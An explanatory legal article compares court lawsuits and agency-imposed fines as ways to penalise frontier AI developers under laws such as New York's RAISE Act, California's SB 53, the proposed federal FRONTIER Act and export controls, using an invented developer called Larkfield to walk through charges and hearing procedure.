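# Administrative penalties for AI developers who breach safety standards

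## What an administrative penalty is

An administrative penalty is a fine that a government agency imposes through its own proceedings, without first winning a case in court. It is a type of civil penalty, which is money that a person or company must pay the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. American agencies use civil penalties against banks, mine operators, broadcasters and polluters, and legislators have begun to write them into AI safety laws. The agency that imposes an administrative penalty has usually also investigated the breach and brought the charge. Supporters value this arrangement for its speed, but critics have attacked it as unfair for decades.

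A 1990 statute on inflation adjustments, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 28*, gives a working definition of the wider class of penalties that includes administrative ones. Federal law must set the penalty's amount or maximum, and an agency must assess or enforce it through either an administrative proceeding or a civil action in federal court. A civil action is a lawsuit, in this case one where a government lawyer asks a court to order the penalty. A penalty is administrative only if the agency imposes it through its own proceeding.

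Statutes use different names for these penalties. The laws of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, use "forfeiture", and postal laws use "fine". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, studied them in *Civil Money Penalties as a Sanction* (1972). The study treats these penalties alike, whatever the name, as long as the sanction is civil and an agency or court can collect the money.

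### How it differs from other sanctions

A criminal fine requires a conviction in a criminal proceeding, and no agency can impose one. According to ACUS, a conviction also brings disgrace and legal disabilities, and the government must honor special procedural protections to obtain it. A civil penalty involves no conviction but can be just as large.

Damages compensate an injured person and are set by the size of the loss, whereas a civil penalty does not require a victim. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) forfeitures go to the Treasury under the U.S. Code's *Forfeitures*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, can seek up to $725,000 per violation even when no investor lost money, and it need not pass what it collects to those who did, according to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024). The majority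 in that case concluded that such penalties exist to punish and deter. *Agency Assessment and Mitigation of Civil Money Penalties* (1979), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), attributes their effect on behavior largely to certainty and uniform amounts, but allows that some cases call for an amount tailored to take away what the offender gained.

That last aim comes close to repayment of profits, which lawyers call disgorgement. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC can obtain disgorgement in a civil action without proving that investors lost anything. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) report in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* that the ruling settled a split among the appeals courts. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Pecuniary Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*,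 the remedy takes away unjust gains and does not compensate for losses. So disgorgement, like a penalty, can apply where nobody lost money. But disgorgement is limited to what the company gained, so a company that didn't profit from its breach may still owe a penalty even though it has no gains to repay.

An injunction is a court's order to do something or stop doing it, and by itself it costs the company no money. Agencies issue a similar order, called a cease-and-desist order. One decision can combine several of these sanctions. In 2020 the SEC ended its case against the investment adviser George Jarkesy and his firm with an order that imposed a $300,000 civil penalty and three sanctions that were not penalties. The order told both to stop violating the fraud provisions, made the firm disgorge earnings and barred Jarkesy from the securities industry.

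### Route (a): a court orders the penalty

The three routes to a civil penalty differ in who decides the case and when the company has to pay. Explaining them requires a few legal terms. The Administrative Procedure Act is the federal statute that governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review the results. An administrative law judge is an agency official who hears evidence and issues a first decision. An Article III court is a federal court whose judges, under Article III of the Constitution, hold office for life and have a salary that cannot be cut.

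The oldest way for the government to recover a civil penalty is to sue in court from the start. This is also the default, since Title 28 of the U.S. Code allows a civil action whenever a statute sets a civil penalty without specifying how to recover it.

1. An agency investigates a suspected breach. Many statutes then require it to hand the case to the Department of Justice, though some agencies, the SEC among them, can sue for themselves.
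2. The government's lawyer files a complaint in a federal district court, ordinarily within five years of the date on which the claim arose.
3. Both sides gather documents and testimony under the court's rules and present them at a trial.
4. A jury decides what happened, if either side asks for one, and the judge decides what the law means.
5. If the government wins, the court enters a judgment that states the amount.

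The agency is only an accuser, and the jury does not have to give its account of events any special weight. The company owes nothing until the court enters judgment.

### Route (b): the agency imposes a binding penalty

An agency that imposes an administrative penalty acts as both prosecutor and court. Lawyers call its decision in a particular case an adjudication, to distinguish it from making a general rule.

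1. The agency's staff investigate, and its leaders approve charges.
2. The agency's enforcement lawyers present the case at a hearing before an administrative law judge, or sometimes before the leaders themselves. The company answers the charges and offers its own evidence. No jury sits.
3. The administrative law judge issues a first decision on the facts, the law and the amount.
4. The agency's leaders may review that decision and then issue a final order.
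5. The company may ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside. The court works from the agency's record and hears no witnesses.

The agency finds the facts, and the reviewing court must accept them if they rest on substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind could accept. The agency also interprets the law first, but a company that appeals can have the court rule on the agency's interpretation.

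The agency's order makes the penalty due once the order becomes final. Under the system that ACUS recommended to Congress in 1972, a company that misses its deadline to appeal can no longer contest the penalty. If the government later sues to collect, the company cannot raise any issue that it raised, or could have raised, on appeal. The U.S. Code applies the same idea to certain false claims against the government, barring the court in a collection suit from reviewing the amount. Some agencies can collect without suing. The Defense Health Agency may deduct a final penalty from any sum that the government owes the offender, under the federal regulation *Collection of penalties and assessments* (eCFR). The SEC could garnish an offender's wages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

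By 1986, Congress had passed more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties themselves, according to a count Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited in her dissent in *Jarkesy*. She listed some two dozen agencies with that power. The majority in that case restricted it.

### Route (c): the agency issues an order that binds only after a trial

In the third route, a case starts at the agency and goes to a jury if the company refuses to pay. The best-known version is the FCC's procedure, which eight of nine Supreme Court justices upheld in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

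1. The agency sends the company a notice that names the laws it suspects the company of breaking and the facts behind the suspicion.
2. The company responds in writing.
3. The agency issues a nonbinding penalty order. The order finds the company liable and states an amount, but creates no duty to pay.
4. The company chooses. It can pay and ask a court of appeals to review the order on the agency's record, or it can do nothing.
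5. If the company does nothing, the agency may refer the case to the Department of Justice, which has five years from the date of the order to sue and may decide not to.
6. A district court holds a trial *de novo*, meaning that it decides the whole case afresh.
7. If the government wins, the court orders payment.

If a company waits for the trial, a jury decides the facts and a judge interprets the law independently, and neither gives the agency's findings any weight. If the company pays at step 4, it gives up that trial, and a court of appeals without a jury then reviews the agency's factual findings under a deferential standard, much as in route (b).

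The company owes nothing until a court orders payment. Until then, the FCC's figure accrues no interest, the company incurs no penalty for ignoring it, and the agency may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. Binding and nonbinding orders can use the same stern language about liability, so the practical way to tell them apart is to check what the agency can do to a company that ignores the order. A single statute can provide for both kinds. The Communications Act also lets the FCC impose penalties through a formal hearing with limited court review, although in practice the FCC does not use that option.

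### The arguments over agency penalties

The modern case for letting agencies decide penalties themselves grew out of the difficulty of taking small cases to court. In fiscal 1971 federal agencies collected well over $10 million in more than 15,000 cases, an average of less than $1,000 each. Under most of the statutes then in force, an agency had to win a fresh trial in district court before it could impose a penalty, which was rarely worthwhile for either side over $1,000. Agencies therefore settled well over 90 percent of their cases. ACUS criticized the results because regulators took whatever they could collect and some of the accused felt forced into unfair settlements. Several administrators also warned that some of the worst offenders refused to settle and escaped penalties altogether.

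It proposed route (b) as the remedy where cases were numerous, speed mattered, disputes called for specialized knowledge, questions of law were rare, and penalties needed to be consistent across offenders. Agency decisions made most sense under those conditions, it thought. These considerations should normally be decisive when a penalty was unlikely to exceed $5,000, in its view, and were still worth weighing when the sums were large. In her *Jarkesy* dissent, Sotomayor adds transparency, reasoned decisions and political accountability to the possible benefits, but acknowledges that others think them overstated.

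Some items on this list fit frontier AI better than others. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a legal threshold, which current US laws set at more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies do this, so there will not be many small cases to keep out of the courts. The statutes are also so new that many questions about their meaning are still open. The need for expertise is a better argument for administrative penalties, because a randomly chosen jury would find it hard to judge whether a developer's test for dangerous capabilities was any good. But a jury could decide many other violations, such as filing a report late, without that expertise.

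The main objection is that the same body investigates, prosecutes and judges. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Jarkesy*, pointed out that the commissioners who approved the charges could also preside over the case and decide it, and that the administrative law judge who initially heard it worked for the same agency. If a defendant appeals within the agency, the commissioners can raise the penalty. Gorsuch cited a 2017 article by Thornley and Blount reporting that the SEC won about 90 percent of its contested in-house cases and 69 percent of those it took to court. The gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the SEC chose where to bring each case and may have kept the easier ones in-house.

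ACUS's *Use of APA Formal Procedures In Civil Money Penalty Proceedings* (1993) urged agencies to ensure that the officials who preside over penalty hearings do not report to the prosecuting staff, receive evaluations from them or consult them privately. This protects the hearing, but it only partly answers the objection, because the agency's leaders may still both approve the charges and sign the final order.

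The speed of agency hearings also looks less certain than it did in 1972. By 1993 ACUS acknowledged complaints that formal hearings had themselves become slow and expensive, and it suggested deadlines and limits on the exchange of evidence. In Jarkesy's case, the SEC brought charges in 2013 and its administrative law judge ruled in 2014, but the final order did not come until 2020.

### An invented case: Larkfield

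Suppose that Larkfield, an invented frontier developer, has published a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. In it, Larkfield promises to test before each release whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Three things then happen, each of which could support a separate charge, or count.

- Count 1: Larkfield releases a new model without running the test.
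- Count 2: Larkfield says publicly that it ran the test.
- Count 3: A safety incident later occurs with the model, and Larkfield reports it to the government ten days after the legal deadline.

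## Which AI safety laws let an agency impose the penalty

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a state agency fine an AI developer without going to court, but only over registration paperwork and unpaid fees. If a developer skips a safety test or lies about it, the state attorney general has to sue. California's SB 53 also relies on lawsuits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would rely on them except in emergencies. The federal government can already impose administrative penalties on AI developers through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but Congress did not write those controls as AI safety rules.

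| Law or bill | Breach | Who imposes the penalty | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own safety framework | A court, in a suit by the state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, section 1427 (New York) | The same four kinds of breach | A court, in a suit by the state attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
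| RAISE Act, section 1428 (New York) | Missing or false disclosure statement, unpaid share of oversight costs | An office in the Department of Financial Services, after notice and hearing | $1,000 a day, plus any costs owed | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 (federal) | Breach of transparency, reporting or outside-assessment duties | A court, in a suit by the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026 |
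| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) (federal) | Missing or false disclosure statement, unpaid fee | A court, in a suit by the same officials | $10,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |
| Export Control Reform Act (federal) | Exporting without a required license and other export violations | The Commerce Department, after a hearing | $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | In force since 2018 |

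Nothing in the table uses route (c), in which an agency's order binds only after a trial.

### New York: lawsuits for safety, agency fines for paperwork

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendment containing the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

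Section 1427 of that text gives the attorney general the main penalty power. She may bring a civil action against a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its safety framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
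- fails to follow its own safety framework.

The amount depends on how severe the violation was, up to the caps in the table. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. But section 1427 provides a penalty only for large developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no fine under the Act.

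If Larkfield is large enough, its model operates in New York, and the events occur in 2027, the attorney general would bring all three counts. Count 1, the skipped biological-weapons test, is a failure to follow its own framework. Count 2, the claim to have run the test, is a false statement about compliance, unless Larkfield made it reasonably and in good faith.

Count 3, the late incident report, applies only if the event was a critical safety incident, which New York's Act defines narrowly. For instance, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the incident qualifies, Larkfield had 72 hours to report it once it had enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. A report ten days after that deadline would arrive on the thirteenth day. California allows 15 days, so the same report could be on time there.

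Larkfield's maximum total penalty depends on the meaning of "subsequent" violation, which the Act does not define. If a court treated one count as the first violation and the other two as subsequent ones, Larkfield could owe up to $7 million. If "subsequent" means a violation committed after an earlier judgment, the maximum would be $3 million.

Section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), gives the agency its own power to impose penalties. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The developer must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering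 the Act.

If a developer fails to file, files false information or does not pay, the office that runs the scheme may levy a penalty "after notice and hearing". This is route (b). The penalty is fixed at $1,000 a day, so the office can decide whether to penalize but not the daily amount. If Larkfield filed its statement 60 days late, it would owe $60,000. It would have to stay unregistered for about two years and nine months to reach the $1 million that a court could impose for a single safety violation.

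The agency's fine is in addition to any other penalty under the Act. A missing disclosure statement arguably also falls under section 1427, which covers failure to transmit a required document. If so, the attorney general could sue a developer over a missing statement for which the agency had already fined it.

Section 1428 contains little about procedure beyond those four words. It has no rule on who presides at the hearing, how much proof the office needs or how closely a court may review the result. New York's general administrative law has to fill those gaps, along with any rules the office adopts under section 1429. The Act's terms also don't match. The duty to file falls on a "large frontier developer", which the Act defines, but the penalty applies to a person who operates a "large frontier model", which it does not. The context makes the intended meaning fairly plain, so a company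 that relied on the mismatch would probably lose.

### What New York's enforcers have done so far

The office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The department's filing guidance includes a requirement that developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models within 30 days after each quarter ends.

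How DIGIT will use its penalty power is still unclear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. Section 1428 is not yet in force, so DIGIT cannot have fined anyone under it.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own enforcement team on November 17. Its incoming head is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, and hiring is underway, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the team will lead the office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and that the office has encouraged AI industry employees to come forward as whistleblowers.

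DIGIT cannot decide these lawsuits, but it may supply evidence for them. It receives the incident reports and risk summaries, and the Act requires it to consider passing them to the attorney general. The Paypers reports that DIGIT will also review developers' safety frameworks with a new research center at Binghamton University. In Larkfield's case, DIGIT's staff might be the first officials to notice that the test results were missing. They could give the attorney general the evidence, but a court would decide whether Larkfield broke the law and what it owed.

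### California and Illinois

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Their main penalty clauses are also similar. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for the same four kinds of breach by a large frontier developer. The cap does not rise for later violations, and only the state attorney general may sue for the penalty.

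California has no counterpart to New York's section 1428. Its Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, but SB 53 does not let it fine developers. Larkfield would face a lawsuit in California over Counts 1 and 2, and over Count 3 only if it also missed the 15-day deadline.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles SB 53 but adds independent audits of safety compliance, so an outside auditor could find a breach like Larkfield's skipped test before officials do.

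### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

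The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports, keep a register of developers and license the outside organizations that assess the largest ones. But the Under Secretary could not impose a penalty for breaking any of these rules. Under section 4, the U.S. attorney general would have to sue to collect it, and could also ask the court for an injunction.

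A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal incident reports could sue for the same penalty. To keep state and federal suits from conflicting, the bill normally requires the state to notify federal officials before it files. The U.S. attorney general may then join the case, and a federal suit over the same violations puts the state's suit on hold.

Unlike New York's law, Section 4 covers every frontier developer, whatever its size, although some duties apply only to large ones. The bill defines a large developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Section 4 also counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation, so ten days of lateness under Count 3 could cost Larkfield up to $10 million. In New York, the maximum would be $1 million if it were a first violation.

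Count 2 would be harder to bring under the federal bill than under New York's RAISE Act. The bill bans false statements only in the report a developer publishes when it releases a model, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate. If Larkfield claimed in a press interview that it had run the test, the ban would not apply. The RAISE Act covers false statements about compliance wherever a large developer makes them, even if the developer does not know they are false, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

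The federal bill's registration clause is the most direct comparison with New York's agency penalty, because both schemes require nearly the same information about names, offices, owners and contacts. New York lets DIGIT fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day after a hearing. The federal bill sets the penalty at $10,000 a day but requires an attorney general to sue for it.

Section 5 applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an assessor, denying it access or failing to respond to its findings. The assessor could refer violations to the attorneys general. Section 5 sets no penalty for having inadequate safeguards, and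 a poor assessment is not in itself a violation.

Sections 4 and 5 do not provide for an agency hearing, set a special standard of proof or require courts to defer to the Under Secretary. Such provisions are largely unnecessary because these penalties follow route (a). The Under Secretary would still influence the outcome by writing the rules on what a safety framework must contain. The bill does provide for an agency hearing on emergency orders, which suspend or restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

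If it became law, the bill could also undo part of New York's scheme. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a ban on new state obligations concerning transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general would instead enforce the federal law. It is uncertain whether section 1428 would survive. A company could argue that registration is a transparency duty, and the state could answer that it is a separate one.

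Some earlier proposals would have given a federal agency more control over the release of models. Senator Mitt Romney's S. 5616, introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended the following month. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 for a new agency that would license the most dangerous systems. The FRONTIER Act does not generally require models to be licensed, so outside emergencies its regulator would rely on reports, assessments and the threat of a lawsuit.

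### Export controls: the existing federal penalties

The Commerce Department can already penalize AI developers that break export rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods, so they can apply to AI companies.

The procedure is route (b). It starts with a charging letter. An administrative law judge then recommends a decision, and an under secretary of commerce issues the final order. The 2018 Act allows a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Commerce Department can also revoke a company's export licenses or bar it from exporting.

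These penalties can be very large because they can reach twice the transaction's value. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle the bureau's charges over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. By comparison, New York's DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day.

None of Larkfield's three counts is an export violation. The department could bring a case only if Larkfield had also broken export rules, for example by sending controlled technology abroad without a required license. Export controls therefore let the federal government heavily penalize a developer for transferring a dangerous model to the wrong recipient, but not for failing to test it.

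The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

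A forced withdrawal is not a penalty, because the company pays the government nothing, although 19 days without its best products may cost it more than many fines. The company also has weaker procedural protections against a withdrawal than against a fine. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and judicial review, so the department can restrict a technology without the formal hearing it must offer before fining a company for breaking the restriction.

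### Why legislators have mostly chosen lawsuits

Legislators have said little in public about this choice. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act state in their summary who may sue, but they don't explain why a court should impose the penalty instead of the Under Secretary. Hochul said she objected to the first RAISE Act because it was vague. Her amendment brought the law closer to California's, which helps to explain the wording of section 1427. But the version she objected to already relied on suits by the attorney general.

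Practical reasons probably contributed to the choice of lawsuits over agency penalties. An agency that imposes penalties needs different staff to prosecute cases and to judge them. DIGIT had no full-time staff until September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary does not exist yet. Attorneys general already have litigators and can use existing courts, even if they must hire AI specialists. Lawsuits also fit a bill that shares enforcement between federal and state officials, because a state attorney general can sue under a federal statute but could not easily run a hearing inside the Commerce Department.

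Members of Congress also have a constitutional reason to be cautious about letting an agency impose penalties. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Jarkesy*, a court might throw out a penalty that a federal agency imposes without a jury. A bill that sends penalties to court from the start avoids that risk. This reason is weaker for state legislators, because the federal right to a civil jury does not bind the states.

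New York's exception makes sense on these terms. A hearing officer can easily determine whether a company filed a form by January 1, without judging the quality of a safety test. The penalties for short delays are also small, so ACUS's argument about cases not worth taking to court applies. That argument would soon weaken at the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day, since a developer that stayed unregistered for 100 days would owe $1 million.

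## How the agency hearing works

None of the laws in the table would send Larkfield's three counts to an agency hearing, so this section assumes that Congress has let the Commerce Department impose penalties for such breaches itself, after a hearing "on the record". That phrase in a statute requires the agency to follow the formal procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 554, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers notice and separates prosecutors from judges. Section 556 governs the hearing and section 557 the decision. The Act leaves deadlines and many other details to each agency, so this section also assumes that the department would apply its existing rules for export penalties.

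### From the investigation to the charges

A case usually begins with a request for documents. If Larkfield refused, the department could issue a subpoena where a statute authorized it, but only a federal court could enforce it. Courts rarely refuse to enforce these subpoenas. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably specific and the documents must be relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence of a breach, so the department's staff could demand Larkfield's test logs, release approvals and messages about the incident just to check whether it had complied.

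Many agencies then describe the likely charges to the company and let it argue against them. The SEC calls its version a Wells notice. If the two sides don't settle, the department serves a charging letter. Section 554 requires timely notice of the hearing's time and place, the agency's legal authority, and the facts and law the agency relies on. For Count 1, the letter should identify the model, the release date and the promise in the safety framework that Larkfield broke. If the letter alleged only that Larkfield "failed to follow its framework", the company would have to guess what it had done wrong.

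Under the export rules, a company has 30 days to answer and must include any request for a hearing with its answer. A company that ignores the letter defaults, and the department can treat the letter's allegations as true. Suppose Larkfield answers in time. It admits that it never tested the final model but says it tested an earlier version and thought the two were similar enough. On Count 3, it argues that the reporting period began later than the department claims.

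### Evidence and the hearing

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The Administrative Procedure Act gives no such general right, so what each side can demand in an agency hearing depends on the agency's rules. The export rules allow written questions, document requests and, with the administrative law judge's permission, depositions.

The judge runs the hearing much as a trial judge would, but under looser rules of evidence. Section 556, also in the National Archives text, allows any oral or documentary evidence, although agencies are supposed to exclude irrelevant or repetitive material. The judge could therefore admit a written statement from an outside tester who does not appear at the hearing, even if a court would reject it as hearsay. The department has the burden of proof.

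Larkfield may present its own evidence, rebut the department's and cross-examine witnesses as far as needed to bring out the facts fully. Cross-examination would matter most in deciding whether the two versions were close enough. The department's expert might testify that later training had made the model better at biology, and Larkfield's lawyer could ask what measurements supported that.

The transcript, exhibits and filings form the exclusive record for the decision. If the decision relies on an important fact from elsewhere, such as a published finding about what similar models can do, Larkfield can ask for a chance to disprove it.

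### The first decision and the final order

Under section 557, both sides may propose findings before the judge decides and object to the decision afterwards. The decision must give findings and reasons on every important issue of fact and law, and on the sanction. At many agencies, the decision becomes final unless someone appeals or the agency's leaders take up the case, but contested export cases always go to the under secretary.

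The official who makes the final decision has nearly all the powers of the administrative law judge who made the first one, and can reject the judge's findings without hearing any witnesses. Suppose the judge believes Larkfield's chief engineer and dismisses Count 2, the false-statement charge, because the error was an honest mistake. The under secretary could read the same transcript, disbelieve the engineer and restore the charge, as long as the final order explained why.

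### When the statute requires only an informal hearing

Some statutes require a hearing but not the formal procedure. The Clean Water Act requires a formal hearing only for its larger class of penalties. The smaller class, which Congress capped at $25,000 in total before inflation adjustments, is exempt from sections 554 and 556 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and the agency must provide only a reasonable opportunity to be heard and present evidence.

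In an informal hearing, Larkfield would lose its statutory rights to an administrative law judge, cross-examination and a decision based only on the record. An ordinary agency employee could preside and might decide the case from written submissions. Larkfield could still appear with a lawyer under section 555 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which also applies to informal proceedings.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process sets the minimum procedures the agency must follow. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the company could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. For Count 3, emails with timestamps might settle the matter, so an exchange of documents could be enough. Count 2 depends on what Larkfield's staff believed when they said the company had run the test, so Larkfield has a much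 better claim to question witnesses on that count.

Section 554 also exempts any case that a court can later try from the beginning, so the FCC needs no formal hearing for its nonbinding penalty orders.

### Trade secrets, model weights and classified results

The department could prove most of its case from ordinary business records and would rarely need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model, so Larkfield would object to putting them on government computers. If the department's expert wanted to run the missing test, the judge could allow it on Larkfield's machines and admit only the results as evidence. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let developers impose similar limits on their outside auditors, including review on the premises and restrictions on copying and note-taking.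 Those limits would not automatically apply to hearings.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. The judge can seal an exhibit, restrict who sees it and have the parties file a redacted version for the public. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. Detailed results from testing a model on biological weapons need similar protection even where they have no commercial value, because they might show an attacker which questions the model answers well.

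The classification system generally covers information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it, so such results are not classified merely because they are dangerous. Results from a test that Larkfield ran alone would normally not be covered, but those from a test run with a government laboratory might be. The export rules let the judge order an unclassified summary and compare it with the classified original. If a summary would leave the company unable to defend itself, the judge can give the parties time to arrange access to the original, for instance by getting a security clearance for the company's lawyer.

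A summary may still omit the detail that would have helped Larkfield. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company that had to sell its wind farms on national security grounds was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but the court did not require the government to hand over classified material. If the department's case against Larkfield rested mainly on a classified test, due process might not entitle the company to see the test itself.

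### Can an agency judge its own case fairly?

Among the agency's staff, Section 554 separates the people who prosecute from those who judge. The administrative law judge may not answer to investigators or prosecutors, or discuss a disputed fact with anyone unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. Staff who worked on the prosecution may not help decide that case or a factually related one. Some agencies have written their own versions of these rules. The Energy Department's version, in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, also excludes anyone who will later investigate or prosecute the same case.

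But section 554 exempts the agency's leaders. The under secretary who approved the charges against Larkfield could also sign the final order, the arrangement Gorsuch criticized in *Jarkesy*.

In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency does not violate due process merely by investigating a case and then judging it. A Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his license. The Court presumed that the board's members were honest and compared them to a judge who finds enough evidence for an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. To win, the doctor needed to show that the risk of actual bias or prejudgment was too high to tolerate.

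Comparing an agency head to a judge who signs a warrant makes the agency look somewhat more impartial than it is. Unlike the judge, the agency head may have chosen the target and announced a campaign against that kind of offense. The head may also have to explain to Congress why a prominent case collapsed.

A company can still win a bias objection with specific evidence. Due process disqualifies a decision-maker with a financial stake in the outcome, for example. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court set aside an order because the commission's chairman had given a speech that appeared to prejudge the case. If the under secretary told reporters that Larkfield had lied about its test while Count 2 was pending, the company could file a sworn statement of bias under section 556, and the department would have to rule on it. Without a remark like that,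 the objection would probably fail under *Withrow*.

Congress could avoid much of the problem of an agency judging its own cases by having a separate body decide them. In workplace safety, the Labor Department issues citations and an independent commission decides the contested ones. The Commerce Department takes a small step in this direction in the export cases it prosecutes. It borrows administrative law judges from the Coast Guard to hear them, but its own under secretary makes the final decision.

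### Who appoints and removes the judges

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges are officers under the Constitution. Only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint such officers, and the SEC had left the choice to its staff. One of these judges had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry. Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge or the commissioners. Agencies can fix this defect by having their heads appoint the judges, so the ruling would help Larkfield only if the department had failed to do this. The company would also have to object in time, as Lucia did.

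The law on removing administrative law judges is less settled. By statute, an agency may remove one only for good cause, as found by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. Orrick's *DOJ determines administrative law judges are unconstitutional* explains that a second statute limits the president's power to remove the board's own members. In February 2025 the Department of Justice declared these multiple layers of protection unconstitutional. It had already stopped defending them in a paint company's challenge to a fine imposed by an administrative law judge, according to the Washington Examiner.

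On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal at will. The majority treated the commission's power to decide cases in-house as an executive power, which the president must be able to control. The next day, the Court declined to hear the case of a fired Merit Systems Protection Board member, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That left in place an appeals court's decision that the president could remove her without cause.

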